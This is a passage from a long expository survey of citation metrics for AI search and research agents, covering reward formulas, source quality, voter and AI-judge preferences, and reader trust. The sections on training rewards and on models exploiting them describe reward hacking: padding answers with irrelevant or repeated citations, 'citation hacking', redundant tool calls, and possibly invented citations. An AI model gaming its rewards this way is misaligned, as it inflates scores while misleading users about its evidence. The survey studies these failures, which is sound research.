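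Poor search results can also lead agents to search more. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), agents with a basic keyword search engine made more searches than agents with a better one, but their citations had lower precision and recall. The problem was the search engine, so comparing agents by how often they searched would wrongly suggest that searching more lowers accuracy.

More searching can lead to more citations without more evidence. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), a study of Ai2's research assistant Asta, found that longer searches tended to produce more citations in the text, but the number of references cited was unrelated to the number of relevant papers found. For half of the questions, Asta's report cited more papers than its search had identified as relevant.

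### Using citation scores as training rewards

Developers also use citation scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with high scores. If the model tries a shortcut that raises the score, training will reinforce that shortcut.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a model 0.2 points for each expected fact in its answer, each sentence that its sources fully supported and each citation that passed ALCE's relevance test. They deducted 0.2 points for each failure. An extra citation therefore raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to pass than fail, leaving aside its effect on the sentence's score.

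On the Reddit questions in ELI5, training raised citation precision from 46% to 60% and citation recall from 50% to 61%. The same judge model supplied the rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what that judge scores highly. A model rewarded only for including the expected facts had a citation recall of 41%, compared with 61% for a model trained on the same questions with all three rewards.

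*DR Tulu* uses a more elaborate reward. For each claim, the judge reads all the cited sources together and gives two scores. The support score *r* is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The relevance score *p* is 1 if the sources are relevant and 0 if not. Then

claim score = 2*rp* ÷ (*r* + *p*)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × formatting score

A claim scores zero if both *r* and *p* are zero. An uncited claim scores zero if it needs a source and 1 if it doesn't. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this reward for another research agent.

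For the battery factory answers, the average claim score is 0.60 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.75 for C. The reward therefore gives B nothing for its reprints and ranks C first, which neither accuracy nor the effective citation count does reliably. But adding five sentences that need no source, such as "The next section covers costs", would raise A's average from 0.60 to 0.80, above C's. An agent can also attach irrelevant sources to a claim that already has a good one, because the judge scores the sources as a group. An agent that isn't sure which page contains the evidence is therefore safest citing all of them.

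### Shortcuts and penalties

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call this last shortcut "citation hacking". Their reward includes a coverage score for citing all the evidence an answer needs, and they subtract a penalty for irrelevant citations:

total = 2 × answer score + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Zhang and colleagues first rescale each part by how much it varies among answers to the same question. A one-standard-deviation gain in coverage can therefore outweigh a rise of almost three standard deviations in redundancy. The penalty discourages citations that add nothing, but an agent can still gain by citing many useless pages to find one more that helps. They present the penalty as a precaution and don't report how often their agent cited everything it found.

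An agent can raise its citation precision by copying sources word for word. To discourage this, *DR Tulu* uses a language model during training to compare answers and write new scoring rules, including penalties for undesirable behavior it finds. A separate reward for searching stops growing after three searches.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses agents that cite evidence without relying on it. Its training reward measures whether changing the cited evidence changes the model's judgment of how helpful that evidence is. This is a better indication of whether a system used its source than a support score. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards agents for citing evidence for the facts that lead to an answer, because rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce guesses and invented steps.

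### Evidence that models exploit such rewards

A reward can have a flaw that models don't exploit. The clearest measurement of whether they do comes from tool calls in chemistry, not citations. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a model for making the calls a question needed but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. The model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed. About half were repeats, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. Adding a precision term, which the effective citation count lacks, brought the average down to about three calls.

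*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested a deliberately crude reward on legal questions. The reward was based on the number of citations, legal terms and words in an answer, with no check that the cited cases existed. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, while correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. Most of that fall came from the reward for length, which led the model to write until it reached the word limit and was cut off before the final line, where its yes-or-no answer belonged. The experiment shows that a model will cite more if developers reward unchecked citations, but a reward that checks support might have a different effect.

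Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that the rate of invented citations in open models rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after they were trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the trained models, but not in the three original models that had not had this training. This pattern would fit training that rewarded answers for looking well sourced, but a model that simply follows instructions might also invent a source when asked for one. Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training and concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause.

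During DR Tulu's reinforcement learning, which included a checked citation reward, citation precision rose from 65% to 90% and recall from 52% to 72%, as scored by a different judge model from the one used in training. The citation reward may not explain much of this improvement. When the researchers continued training from the same point, the average benchmark scores were 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the test doesn't measure its earlier contribution.

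None of these studies shows that a commercial search engine or research agent pads its answers because of a citation reward. To show that, someone would need to train the same model with and without the reward and compare the citations. The long reference lists from Google's agent could come from training that rewards volume or from an instruction to be thorough.

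## Citing many weak or repeated sources

An answer can back every statement with a supporting citation and still rest on poor evidence. A check that a page supports a statement doesn't cover who wrote the page or how the writer knew. Suppose an answer says that a new drug halves the risk of stroke. It cites three sources that make this claim: the manufacturer's press release, an anonymous web page and a systematic review (a study that collects and weighs all the trials on a question). Each would add one to the effective citation count, though only the review gives a doctor much reason to prescribe the drug.

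The check can even favour the press release over the review. A careful review might find that the drug halves the risk only in patients under 70, and that the trials were small. A strict judge model would then reject the review as a source for the broad claim that the drug halves the risk, but accept the press release, which includes that claim without qualification.

Evaluators have a practical reason to leave out source quality. A judge can check whether a source supports a statement by reading both, but needs to know about the publisher, the subject and the other evidence to assess the source's quality.

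### Copies are not independent confirmation

In answer B of the battery factory example, three supported statements each cite the corresponding page from answer A and three reprints of the company's press release. The effective citation count is 12 wherever the pages from answer A got their facts. If those facts also came from the release, the company's press office is the only source for each statement. If they came from separate reporting, each statement has two pieces of evidence behind its four links.

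Copies of a source add little evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the factory is as likely as not to open in 2028. A source would report 2028 with a probability of 0.9 if that date is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. One such report triples the odds (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3), which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Four such reports from sources that investigated separately raise the odds to 81 to 1 (3⁴), or almost 99%. But if the first report is a press release and three websites copy it, they will repeat its date whether or not it is right, so the probability stays at 75%.

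A reprint adds a little evidence if the website checks press releases and would have refused a false one. An evaluator can't measure independence by counting websites, because two newspapers may run the same news agency report, and two articles in one newspaper may rely on different documents. Removing near-identical pages, as the TREC organisers did, catches word-for-word reprints but misses articles that retell the press release in new words. Catching those requires working out where each page got its facts.

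### What people change when they edit citations

For *CiteEval*, researchers mostly from Amazon had people edit citations as well as rate them. In the paper's opening example, an answer about the significance of Newton's first law of motion cites a science-fiction film script for the statement that the law establishes the concept of inertia. The script supports the statement, so the citation passes an ordinary support check, although a physics book or a Wikipedia page would be more credible and informative.

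The researchers gave four language models 300 questions from three datasets, with ten retrieved passages for each question, which produced 1,200 answers. Three annotators separately reviewed every answer. They first decided whether each sentence drew on the passages, and 87% did. For those sentences, they improved the citations by deleting some or adding others from the ten passages, and gave a reason for each change. They then rated the original citations from 1 to 5, and 62% of the ratings were 5.

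| Annotators' decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep the citation | 67.8% |
| Add a citation for missing evidence | 11.3% |
| Delete a misleading citation | 6.9% |
| Add a citation for more credibility | 6.7% |
| Delete a redundant citation | 4.5% |
| Add a better source in place of a cited one | 1.4% |
| Delete a source because a better one is available | 1.3% |

The film script belongs in the last row, so cases like it were rare. Annotators added a source for credibility more often than they deleted one as redundant, which suggests that people often welcome a second source. But the models could choose from only ten passages and were instructed to cite at most three per sentence. Redundant citations could be far more common in a report with a hundred links.

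The existing automatic scores predicted the human ratings poorly. For whole answers, the precision score from ALCE, the 2023 benchmark, had a correlation of 0.17 with the ratings, and a newer precision score that uses GPT-4o and gives credit for partial support had a correlation of −0.04. The researchers' own metric, in which GPT-4o proposes edits and then rates the citations, had a correlation of 0.668.

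Part of that gap comes from missing citations, which the annotators marked down but precision doesn't count. A recall score based on GPT-4o correlated much better with the ratings than either precision score did, at 0.526. When the researchers left uncited sentences out of the ratings, the correlation for ALCE's precision was still only 0.187, but the new metric's fell to 0.502. GPT-4o also used the same rating guidelines as the annotators, which helped it predict their ratings. Even so, precision correlated only weakly with how these annotators rated citations.

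One version of the metric learns from the human ratings how heavily to penalise each kind of edit, and it penalises a missing citation more than a surplus one. This weighting seems right for answers with at most three citations per sentence, but using the metric as a training reward would encourage surplus citations.

To decide that the film script is a poor choice, the judge has to check whether the system had a better source available, so it needs all ten retrieved passages, including those the answer didn't cite. *CiteEval* notes that Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot show users only the cited ones. Developers can sometimes see more. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used OpenAI's programming interface to get the list of pages that ChatGPT's searches returned. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. An evaluator could in principle compare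 the cited pages with the uncited ones, although the programming interface may behave differently from the consumer app. Google's programming interface provides only the sources that Gemini used.

### Sources that an answer lists but doesn't need

Many products show a list of sources next to the answer, and a long list looks thorough even if the text uses little of it. In the DeepTRACE audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure this in two ways:

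uncited sources = listed sources that no statement cites ÷ all listed sources

source necessity = fewest sources that together support every supported statement ÷ all listed sources

In one worked example, an answer lists five sources. Sources 1, 2 and 3 together support every statement that has any support, as do sources 2, 3 and 4. No smaller group does, so source necessity is 3/5, or 60%.

Source necessity gives answer B a low score for its padding. If B's 15 links lead to 15 different pages and the press release contains all three supported facts, one reprint is enough, and B scores 1 out of 15, or 7%. Answer A needs three of its four sources (75%), and answer C needs six of its seven (86%). But B would also score 7% if the nine reprints were nine separate investigations that each confirmed all three facts, because the measure counts corroborating sources as unnecessary.

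| Product | Sources listed per answer | Never cited | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 with search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 32.8% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 31.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 5.5% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call a product acceptable if it cites more than 95% of the sources it lists and at least 80% of the listed sources are necessary to its answer. Only GPT-5's deep research mode passed both tests. YouChat listed by far the most sources but cited only about a third of them.

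A low share of needed sources can mean that the sources repeat each other or that they support few of the relevant statements, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. In Perplexity's reports, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source, which left very few statements that a source could be needed for.

The figures for needed sources should also be read with some caution. The number of needed sources can't exceed the number of supported statements, since one source per statement is always enough. YouChat's answers averaged 53 statements, and about three quarters of the relevant ones were unsupported, which leaves at most 13 or so with support. Yet 63% of 57 sources would mean 36 were needed. The discrepancy is large, though averaging percentages over answers of very different lengths might explain some of it.

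The paper's stated method for finding the needed sources, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, solves a different problem from the one in the worked example. The algorithm pairs as many sources as possible with a different statement each. If two copies of a press release support the same ten statements, one copy is enough, but the algorithm pairs each copy with a separate statement, so both count as needed. If the published results come from this calculation, they miss some of the repetition that the measure is meant to detect. The effect would be largest for reports with many statements per source, such as those from GPT-5's deep research mode, which averaged 142 statements and 18 sources.

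### Scoring the quality of sources

Other evaluators try to score source quality directly. *DR. BENCH* (2025), a set of 214 research tasks, criticises the similarly named DeepResearch Bench for checking whether links match statements while overlooking the credibility of the sources. For each task, experts listed trustworthy pages that contain the necessary information. They preferred official and primary sources and excluded forums and blogs. A report's score is then multiplied by

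1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × share of the listed pages that the report cites + 0.3 × share of its citations that lead to other pages on the same websites)

Suppose the experts list five pages about the battery factory. A report has nine citations, of which one leads to a listed page and two lead to other pages on the same websites. The formula divides by the number of citations plus one, so the multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 1/5 + 0.3 × 2/10), or 1.04. This is slightly above the average multipliers of the thirteen systems that the researchers tested, which ranged from 1.003 to 1.038. The trusted-source list therefore changed the systems' relative scores by less than 4%. An excellent source doesn't raise the multiplier if the experts listed no page from its website.

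Expert rubrics are more flexible because they can describe a good source without naming the exact page. The AI search company Perplexity built *DRACO* (2026) from 100 requests to its own research agent. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, including about five on citing primary sources, and a judge model checks whether a report meets each one. On the citation criteria, the better version of Perplexity's agent scored 64.6%, Google's agent scored 51.5%, and the o3 version of OpenAI's agent scored 45.8%.

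Perplexity's win on its own benchmark is a reason for suspicion, but parts of the design worked against it. The tasks came from requests where Perplexity's users had seemed unhappy with an answer, and the experts had to revise any rubric on which its agent scored above 90%.

A general preference for primary sources is harder to defend, because a primary source can be the least independent one available. In one *DRACO* task, about industrial automation in Saudi Arabia, the authoritative sources that the agent is told to prioritise include company press releases. A press release is the primary source for what a company has announced, but it is a poor source for whether the project is going well. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, point out that organisations may publish only what flatters them, and that an answer about a product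 should also draw on reviews by other people.

Ratings of news outlets can be reused across tasks, but they depend on their makers' judgement just as task-specific lists do. *NewsBench* (2026) sorts cited sources into six types, from primary and scholarly to commercial and informal. It separately flags outlets whose editorial independence suffers from state control, and a formula combines the two judgements into a score from 0 to 100. It gives Al Jazeera as an example of a state-controlled outlet but does not flag the BBC or Deutsche Welle, which also receive state funding. Al Jazeera is among the high-quality outlets in the ratings that *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses.

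These two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, since an outlet can report accurately without being independent of a government. But an AI system that often cites Al Jazeera would score better under one scheme than the other because the people who made the schemes judged the outlet differently. Evaluators have to make such judgments to score quality, but they can publish their lists and show how much the ranking of systems changes when they use someone else's.

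The ratings that Yang used also covered only about 7% of all citations. Only 9% of citations led to news outlets, and although the ratings merge several existing lists and cover 11,520 websites, they lacked a score for more than a quarter of the news outlets that AI systems cited, including heavily cited Chinese and Russian sites.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual pages instead of publishers, so it also works for websites that nobody has rated. It applies eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority, to 3,996 sources cited in response to 100 queries. A judge model calibrated against human labels assigns the scores. But measures like these assess each page separately, so a well-written page copied to ten websites could score highly on all ten without anyone noticing the duplication.

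### Which sites AI search cites

Yang analysed 366,087 citations collected between March and May 2025 from a website where people compare answers from AI search models. Of the citations to rated news outlets, 96% of OpenAI's, 92% of Google's and 90% of Perplexity's were to high-quality outlets. By that standard, low-quality news is a small problem. But social media made up 10% of all citations, slightly more than news did, and outlet ratings are of little use for judging a post by an individual user.

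News citations were also concentrated on a few outlets, especially for OpenAI's models. Reuters received 23% of their news citations, the Associated Press 12%, and the top 20 outlets together 67%. The top 20's share was 32% for Google and 29% for Perplexity. Reuters and the Associated Press are news agencies whose reports many other outlets reprint, so citations to different outlets may not be independent. An answer that cites an agency and two newspapers, for example, may cite the same report three times.

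Which publishers AI systems cite depends heavily on the question. For answers about political parties in September 2025, Mochizuki and colleagues found that the party's own website accounted for 61% to 63% of citations in Japan but 27% to 44% in the United States, depending on the AI system. On US politics, 31% of Gemini's citations were to sites where anyone can publish, such as social media and personal blogs. The answers tended to follow the wording of these pages less closely than that of official or academic ones.

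Answers to commercial questions can cite companies that sell the product. Chen and Koudas asked small models from OpenAI and Google 651 questions about home internet in the United States every day for up to 90 days. Internet providers' own websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 17% of Gemini's. A support check would accept a provider's website as a source for its prices and for a claim about which provider is most reliable. The website is the best source for the prices, but the provider has a commercial interest in the claim about reliability.

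*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment appeared to be written by AI. The study didn't examine how accurate those pages were, and AI-written pages can be useful. But a language model can easily turn one press release into many differently worded articles. Each would pass a support check, and software that looks for near-identical text would miss the repetition.

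### Pages written to be cited

A growing industry advises publishers on how to get AI systems to cite them. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of improving a page's place in search results. Advisers often recommend adding frequently asked questions, a summary box, author details or hidden labels that help software read the page.

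Chen and Koudas tested this advice on a total of 468,037 citations from two markets, home internet and a niche kind of business software. In the home internet data, pages with a question list had 18% more citations than pages without one, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages from the same website. Popular websites use such lists more often, and AI systems cite those websites more for other reasons. In that comparison, none of the other recommended additions made a significant difference either.

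Pages with a title or paragraph that closely matched the questions people asked received more citations than other pages on the same website. But all the measured page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website, while how often and how high ChatGPT's own search ranked a page explained 32%. These are correlations from commercial questions, and the models were small, so larger products may behave differently.

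In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models eight sources in every possible starting position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such effect. ChatGPT also favoured websites that it would have named without searching. Its citations therefore partly reflect the order of the search results and its familiarity with the website, and neither makes a page better evidence.

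Matching a question's wording helps honest and dishonest publishers alike, and readers benefit from pages that answer their questions plainly. But pages written to answer likely questions are a problem for citation scores because models can easily repeat them accurately. A citation to such a page will probably pass a support check, however weak the page's evidence is. Thomas Germain's blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship he invented is an extreme case, since presumably no other page addressed the question.

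Systems that cite many pages don't necessarily use them much. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, compared the number of citations per answer with an influence score for each cited page. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises if the answer refers to the page early, often and in many paragraphs, and if it shares wording with the page.

| Product | Citations per answer | Average influence of a cited page |
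|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Google | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

Perplexity cited more than twice as many pages as ChatGPT, but each page had a much lower influence score. Some of this follows from the way the score works, because an answer with sixteen sources has fewer paragraphs for each. Multiplying the number of pages cited by their average influence roughly corrects for that and still leaves ChatGPT ahead, at about 1.9 to 1.1. News sites were cited often but had an average influence of only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedias. Shared wording can't prove that a system relied on a page, but these results give some reason to think that many of the links in a heavily cited answer contribute little to its text.

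## How readers and AI judges respond to the number of citations

When members of the public compare two AI answers, they tend to prefer the one with more citations, even if some of those citations are irrelevant. Researchers comparing answers about scientific papers care more about whether the citations fit. Most of the evidence comes from votes between pairs of answers, and some comes from experiments in which people rate how much they trust an answer. The usefulness ratings from the 2023 audit don't measure how people respond to citations, because those raters didn't see them.

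### Votes from the public

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on a public website. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous AI search models side by side, and picks the better one. The site recorded 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025.

To find out what wins votes, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts a vote from the difference between the two strengths. They then added features of the answers, such as the number of citations:

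log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + β × (A's citations − B's citations, rescaled)

The coefficient β for the number of citations, which measures how strongly a lead in citations is associated with winning after accounting for the two models' strengths, was 0.209. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as in Yang's re-analysis of the same votes, a one-unit lead multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.209, or 1.23. Between two equally strong models, this would raise the chance of winning for the model with more citations from 50% to 55%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% chance of winning.

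For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim. An answer with more supporting citations than its rival had about a 57% chance of being preferred by users, and so did an answer with more irrelevant ones (coefficients 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

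That conclusion goes a little beyond what the numbers support. Each coefficient corresponds to a typical gap in the number of citations between two answers, and that gap may be larger for one kind of citation than for the other. If supporting citations vary twice as much, equal coefficients mean that one irrelevant citation is associated with twice the gain of one supporting citation. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of both kinds, and voters may like the extra claims rather than the citations.

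More citations can also reflect more searching. One Perplexity model won 64% of its comparisons when it could draw on a large amount of search material and 58% with a medium amount. It cited more with the large amount, but it also had more information to work with. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

Yang looked at the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the voter chose a winner. Voters still preferred longer answers, but the number of citations no longer had a significant effect, and neither did the quality or political leaning of the news outlets. The smaller sample doesn't fully explain this, because with 1,534 votes the standard error of the coefficient would be roughly 0.05 or 0.06, and an effect of 0.209 should still have been significant. The number of citations probably has a weaker effect when both answers cite news, though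 it may not be zero.

### Votes from researchers

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature. Their initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both AI models received the same 30 excerpts from papers, so neither could gain citations by searching more. The site also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. When a second expert judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

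The table gives the coefficients from both sites, with the chance of winning that each implies for equally strong models.

| A's lead of one unit in | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

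On SciArena, the number of citations hardly mattered, and bad citations cost about as much as good ones gained.

A later analysis of SciArena votes even found a preference for fewer citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, took 12,249 comparisons with a clear winner and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy:

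diversity = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Eight citations to one press release have a diversity of 0, while one citation to each of eight sources gives 3.

After adjusting for length and for how much content one answer had that the other lacked, Hou and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. They found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a set of research questions with votes from PhD-level annotators, where the effects were +11.7 and −6.5 points. Those figures are much less certain because the set had only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two AI models.

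The negative effect of citation count applies when diversity stays the same, which mostly means that one answer cites the same sources more often. These voters therefore seem to dislike repetition more than long reference lists. A citation to a new source usually raises both the count and the diversity. If an answer leads by one standard deviation on both measures, the combined effect is roughly −1.7 points on SciArena and +5.2 points on ResearchQA.

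However, the measure can't detect copies at different addresses. If every link in the battery factory answers leads to a different page, diversity is 2.0 for answer A, 2.8 for C and 3.9 for B, even though B cites reprints.

Experts can also favor answers with more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes another voting site, ScienceArena, which invited PhD students and faculty members to vote. For literature reviews, voters consistently preferred the answers that cited more, even when those answers said little about each reference. Answers that discussed a few important papers in depth often lost to answers with longer reference lists. The paper gives examples but no coefficients, so the size of the effect is unknown. Preferring more references is also reasonable in a literature review, where part of the job is to find the relevant papers, and one of the losing answers had only five references.

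### Experiments on trust

Unlike votes, an experiment can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the text around it by showing people similar answers with different citations.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long. Each person saw zero, one or five citations, and the citations were either search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions.

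Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. For such short answers, the first citation apparently accounts for most of the increase in trust.

Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ding and colleagues nevertheless state in the abstract that even random citations raised trust.

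The apparent penalty for random citations is doubtful too. Participants saw only a number, such as [1], and had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. If people trusted only those answers less, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points on average to lower the overall average by 0.27. But the answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Nor did people trust later answers less after checking a random citation. Much of the penalty may therefore come from chance differences between the groups. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

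In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but only some saw its reference links. The links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, especially among people without a college degree. When each search was analyzed separately, the gain was significant for only three of the nine.

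The researchers report that invalid references raised trust just as much as valid ones. However, in seven of the nine searches, they replaced only one reference per answer with a broken or invented one. In the other two, Google's original references already included invented ones. The result shows that readers don't react to one bad link in a list, but they might react differently if every link were bad.

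### How often readers check

Few people open the links in everyday use. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed browsing data that 900 US adults had agreed to share, covering their Google searches in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to the Pew passage quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that the data included 12,593 searches with a summary, so 1% is roughly 126 visits. Some of the other visitors may have had no reason to check, for example because they wanted only a rough answer.

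People check references more in a study, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, but they left most of the references alone even though their task was to judge accuracy.

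More citations can prompt more people to check them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one per answer. Some of that increase comes simply from having five links to hover over instead of one.

The two trust experiments had conflicting results about who checks. Ding and colleagues found that people checked answers more when they trusted them less, which fits the idea that doubt leads people to check. Li and Aral found that people with more trust clicked more but spent less time on the results. Neither experiment can show whether people clicked to verify an answer or just to read more.

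Experts don't necessarily check citations either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't thoroughly check the references in papers they review.

### Why the results differ

A specialist may be able to spot a bad citation without opening the link. SciArena's answers cite papers by author and year, so a researcher in the field may recognise a cited paper and know that it is about something else. Readers can't do this when the citation is only a number. This could explain why SciArena's voters penalised irrelevant citations while Search Arena's did not, even if neither group opened many links. SciArena's voters also had access to the cited sources, but it is unknown how often they checked them.

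The type of question probably matters too. Only 19% of Search Arena's questions asked for a simple fact, and on those the coefficient for length was less than half that on the full dataset. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that one source may be enough for someone who wants a date, but a reader looking for a survey of a field may take a short reference list as a sign that the search missed something.

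The studies also compare different numbers of citations. The first citation makes an answer checkable, but going from six to twelve often adds little. A single coefficient for citation count averages these effects. This pattern would fit Yang's result, since every answer in that comparison had at least one citation.

Finally, the analyses adjust for different things. Zhao and colleagues found a coefficient close to zero for the number of citations, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect in votes from the same site after adjusting for diversity and content. Much of this disagreement could therefore come from whether "more citations" means more sources or more mentions of the same ones. None of these voting studies ran the experiment needed to settle this, which would show voters the same text with randomly assigned numbers of links and separately vary whether the links support it.

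### What AI judges prefer

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which is cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four such judges (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork). The judges saw the answers and their citations but could not open the sources.

| Change in the chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
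|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −12.8 |

All four AI judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, but they disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to score answers, penalised extra citations almost four times as heavily as people did. On the ResearchQA questions, people clearly preferred fewer citations, but none of the judges showed a clear preference for fewer. People also marked answers to these questions down by 10.1 points when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, while the judges applied no comparable penalty.

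Hou and colleagues then altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Swapped addresses are the worst of these faults for a reader who clicks, because the links lead to the wrong pages, whereas a reference with a scrambled title may still link to the right source.

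These judges are fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better. But on a test built from SciArena votes, the best model Zhao and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o3, picked the answer researchers had preferred only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From votes to leaderboards and training

A preference for visible citations can influence AI systems even if nobody scores citations, most directly through leaderboards. Sites like Search Arena and SciArena turn votes into ratings, usually on the Elo scale from chess, where a coefficient of β corresponds to about 174β points. With Search Arena's coefficient of 0.209, a system one standard deviation above its rivals in citations would gain about 36 points, equal to the gap between third and fourth place on SciArena's overall leaderboard in January 2026. With SciArena's own coefficient, the gain would be only 7 points.

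A site can remove the advantage of extra citations by adjusting for them when it ranks the models, since the formula estimates their effect separately from each model's strength. But the adjustment also takes credit away from a system whose extra citations are useful, unless the site checks whether citations support their claims and adjusts only for those that don't.

Developers can also use votes to train a system through reinforcement learning. People or AI judges first choose between two answers, often without instructions on how to treat citations. Developers then train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a voter would choose, and use its predictions to score the system's answers during training.

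If answers with more citations win more votes, the reward model can learn to give them higher scores, even if voters preferred those answers for their content. The system can then raise its scores by adding citations without improving the content. Hou and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, which can come to rely on a feature that merely accompanies good answers.

Even when voters are careful, a reward model trained on their votes may learn to favour citations in general. Suppose that researchers reward supporting citations and penalise irrelevant ones, as on SciArena, and that most citations in the answers they see are supporting. Answers with more citations will then win slightly more often, and a reward model that can't open the sources has trouble telling supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Rewards built from citation scores have faults, but they do involve a check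 of the source.

Judging by Skywork's preferences on SciArena, a system trained to score well with it might instead learn to cite less, and might drop useful citations along with redundant ones. Hou and colleagues recommend giving voters explicit criteria for citations and letting AI judges open the cited documents. With that access, a judge could at least penalise citations for being irrelevant.

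## What the scores say about whether an answer can be trusted

Readers usually want to know whether an answer is true and whether it leaves out anything important. A system can score well on citations with an answer that is false and incomplete, or score badly with one that is entirely correct.

### Supported but out of date

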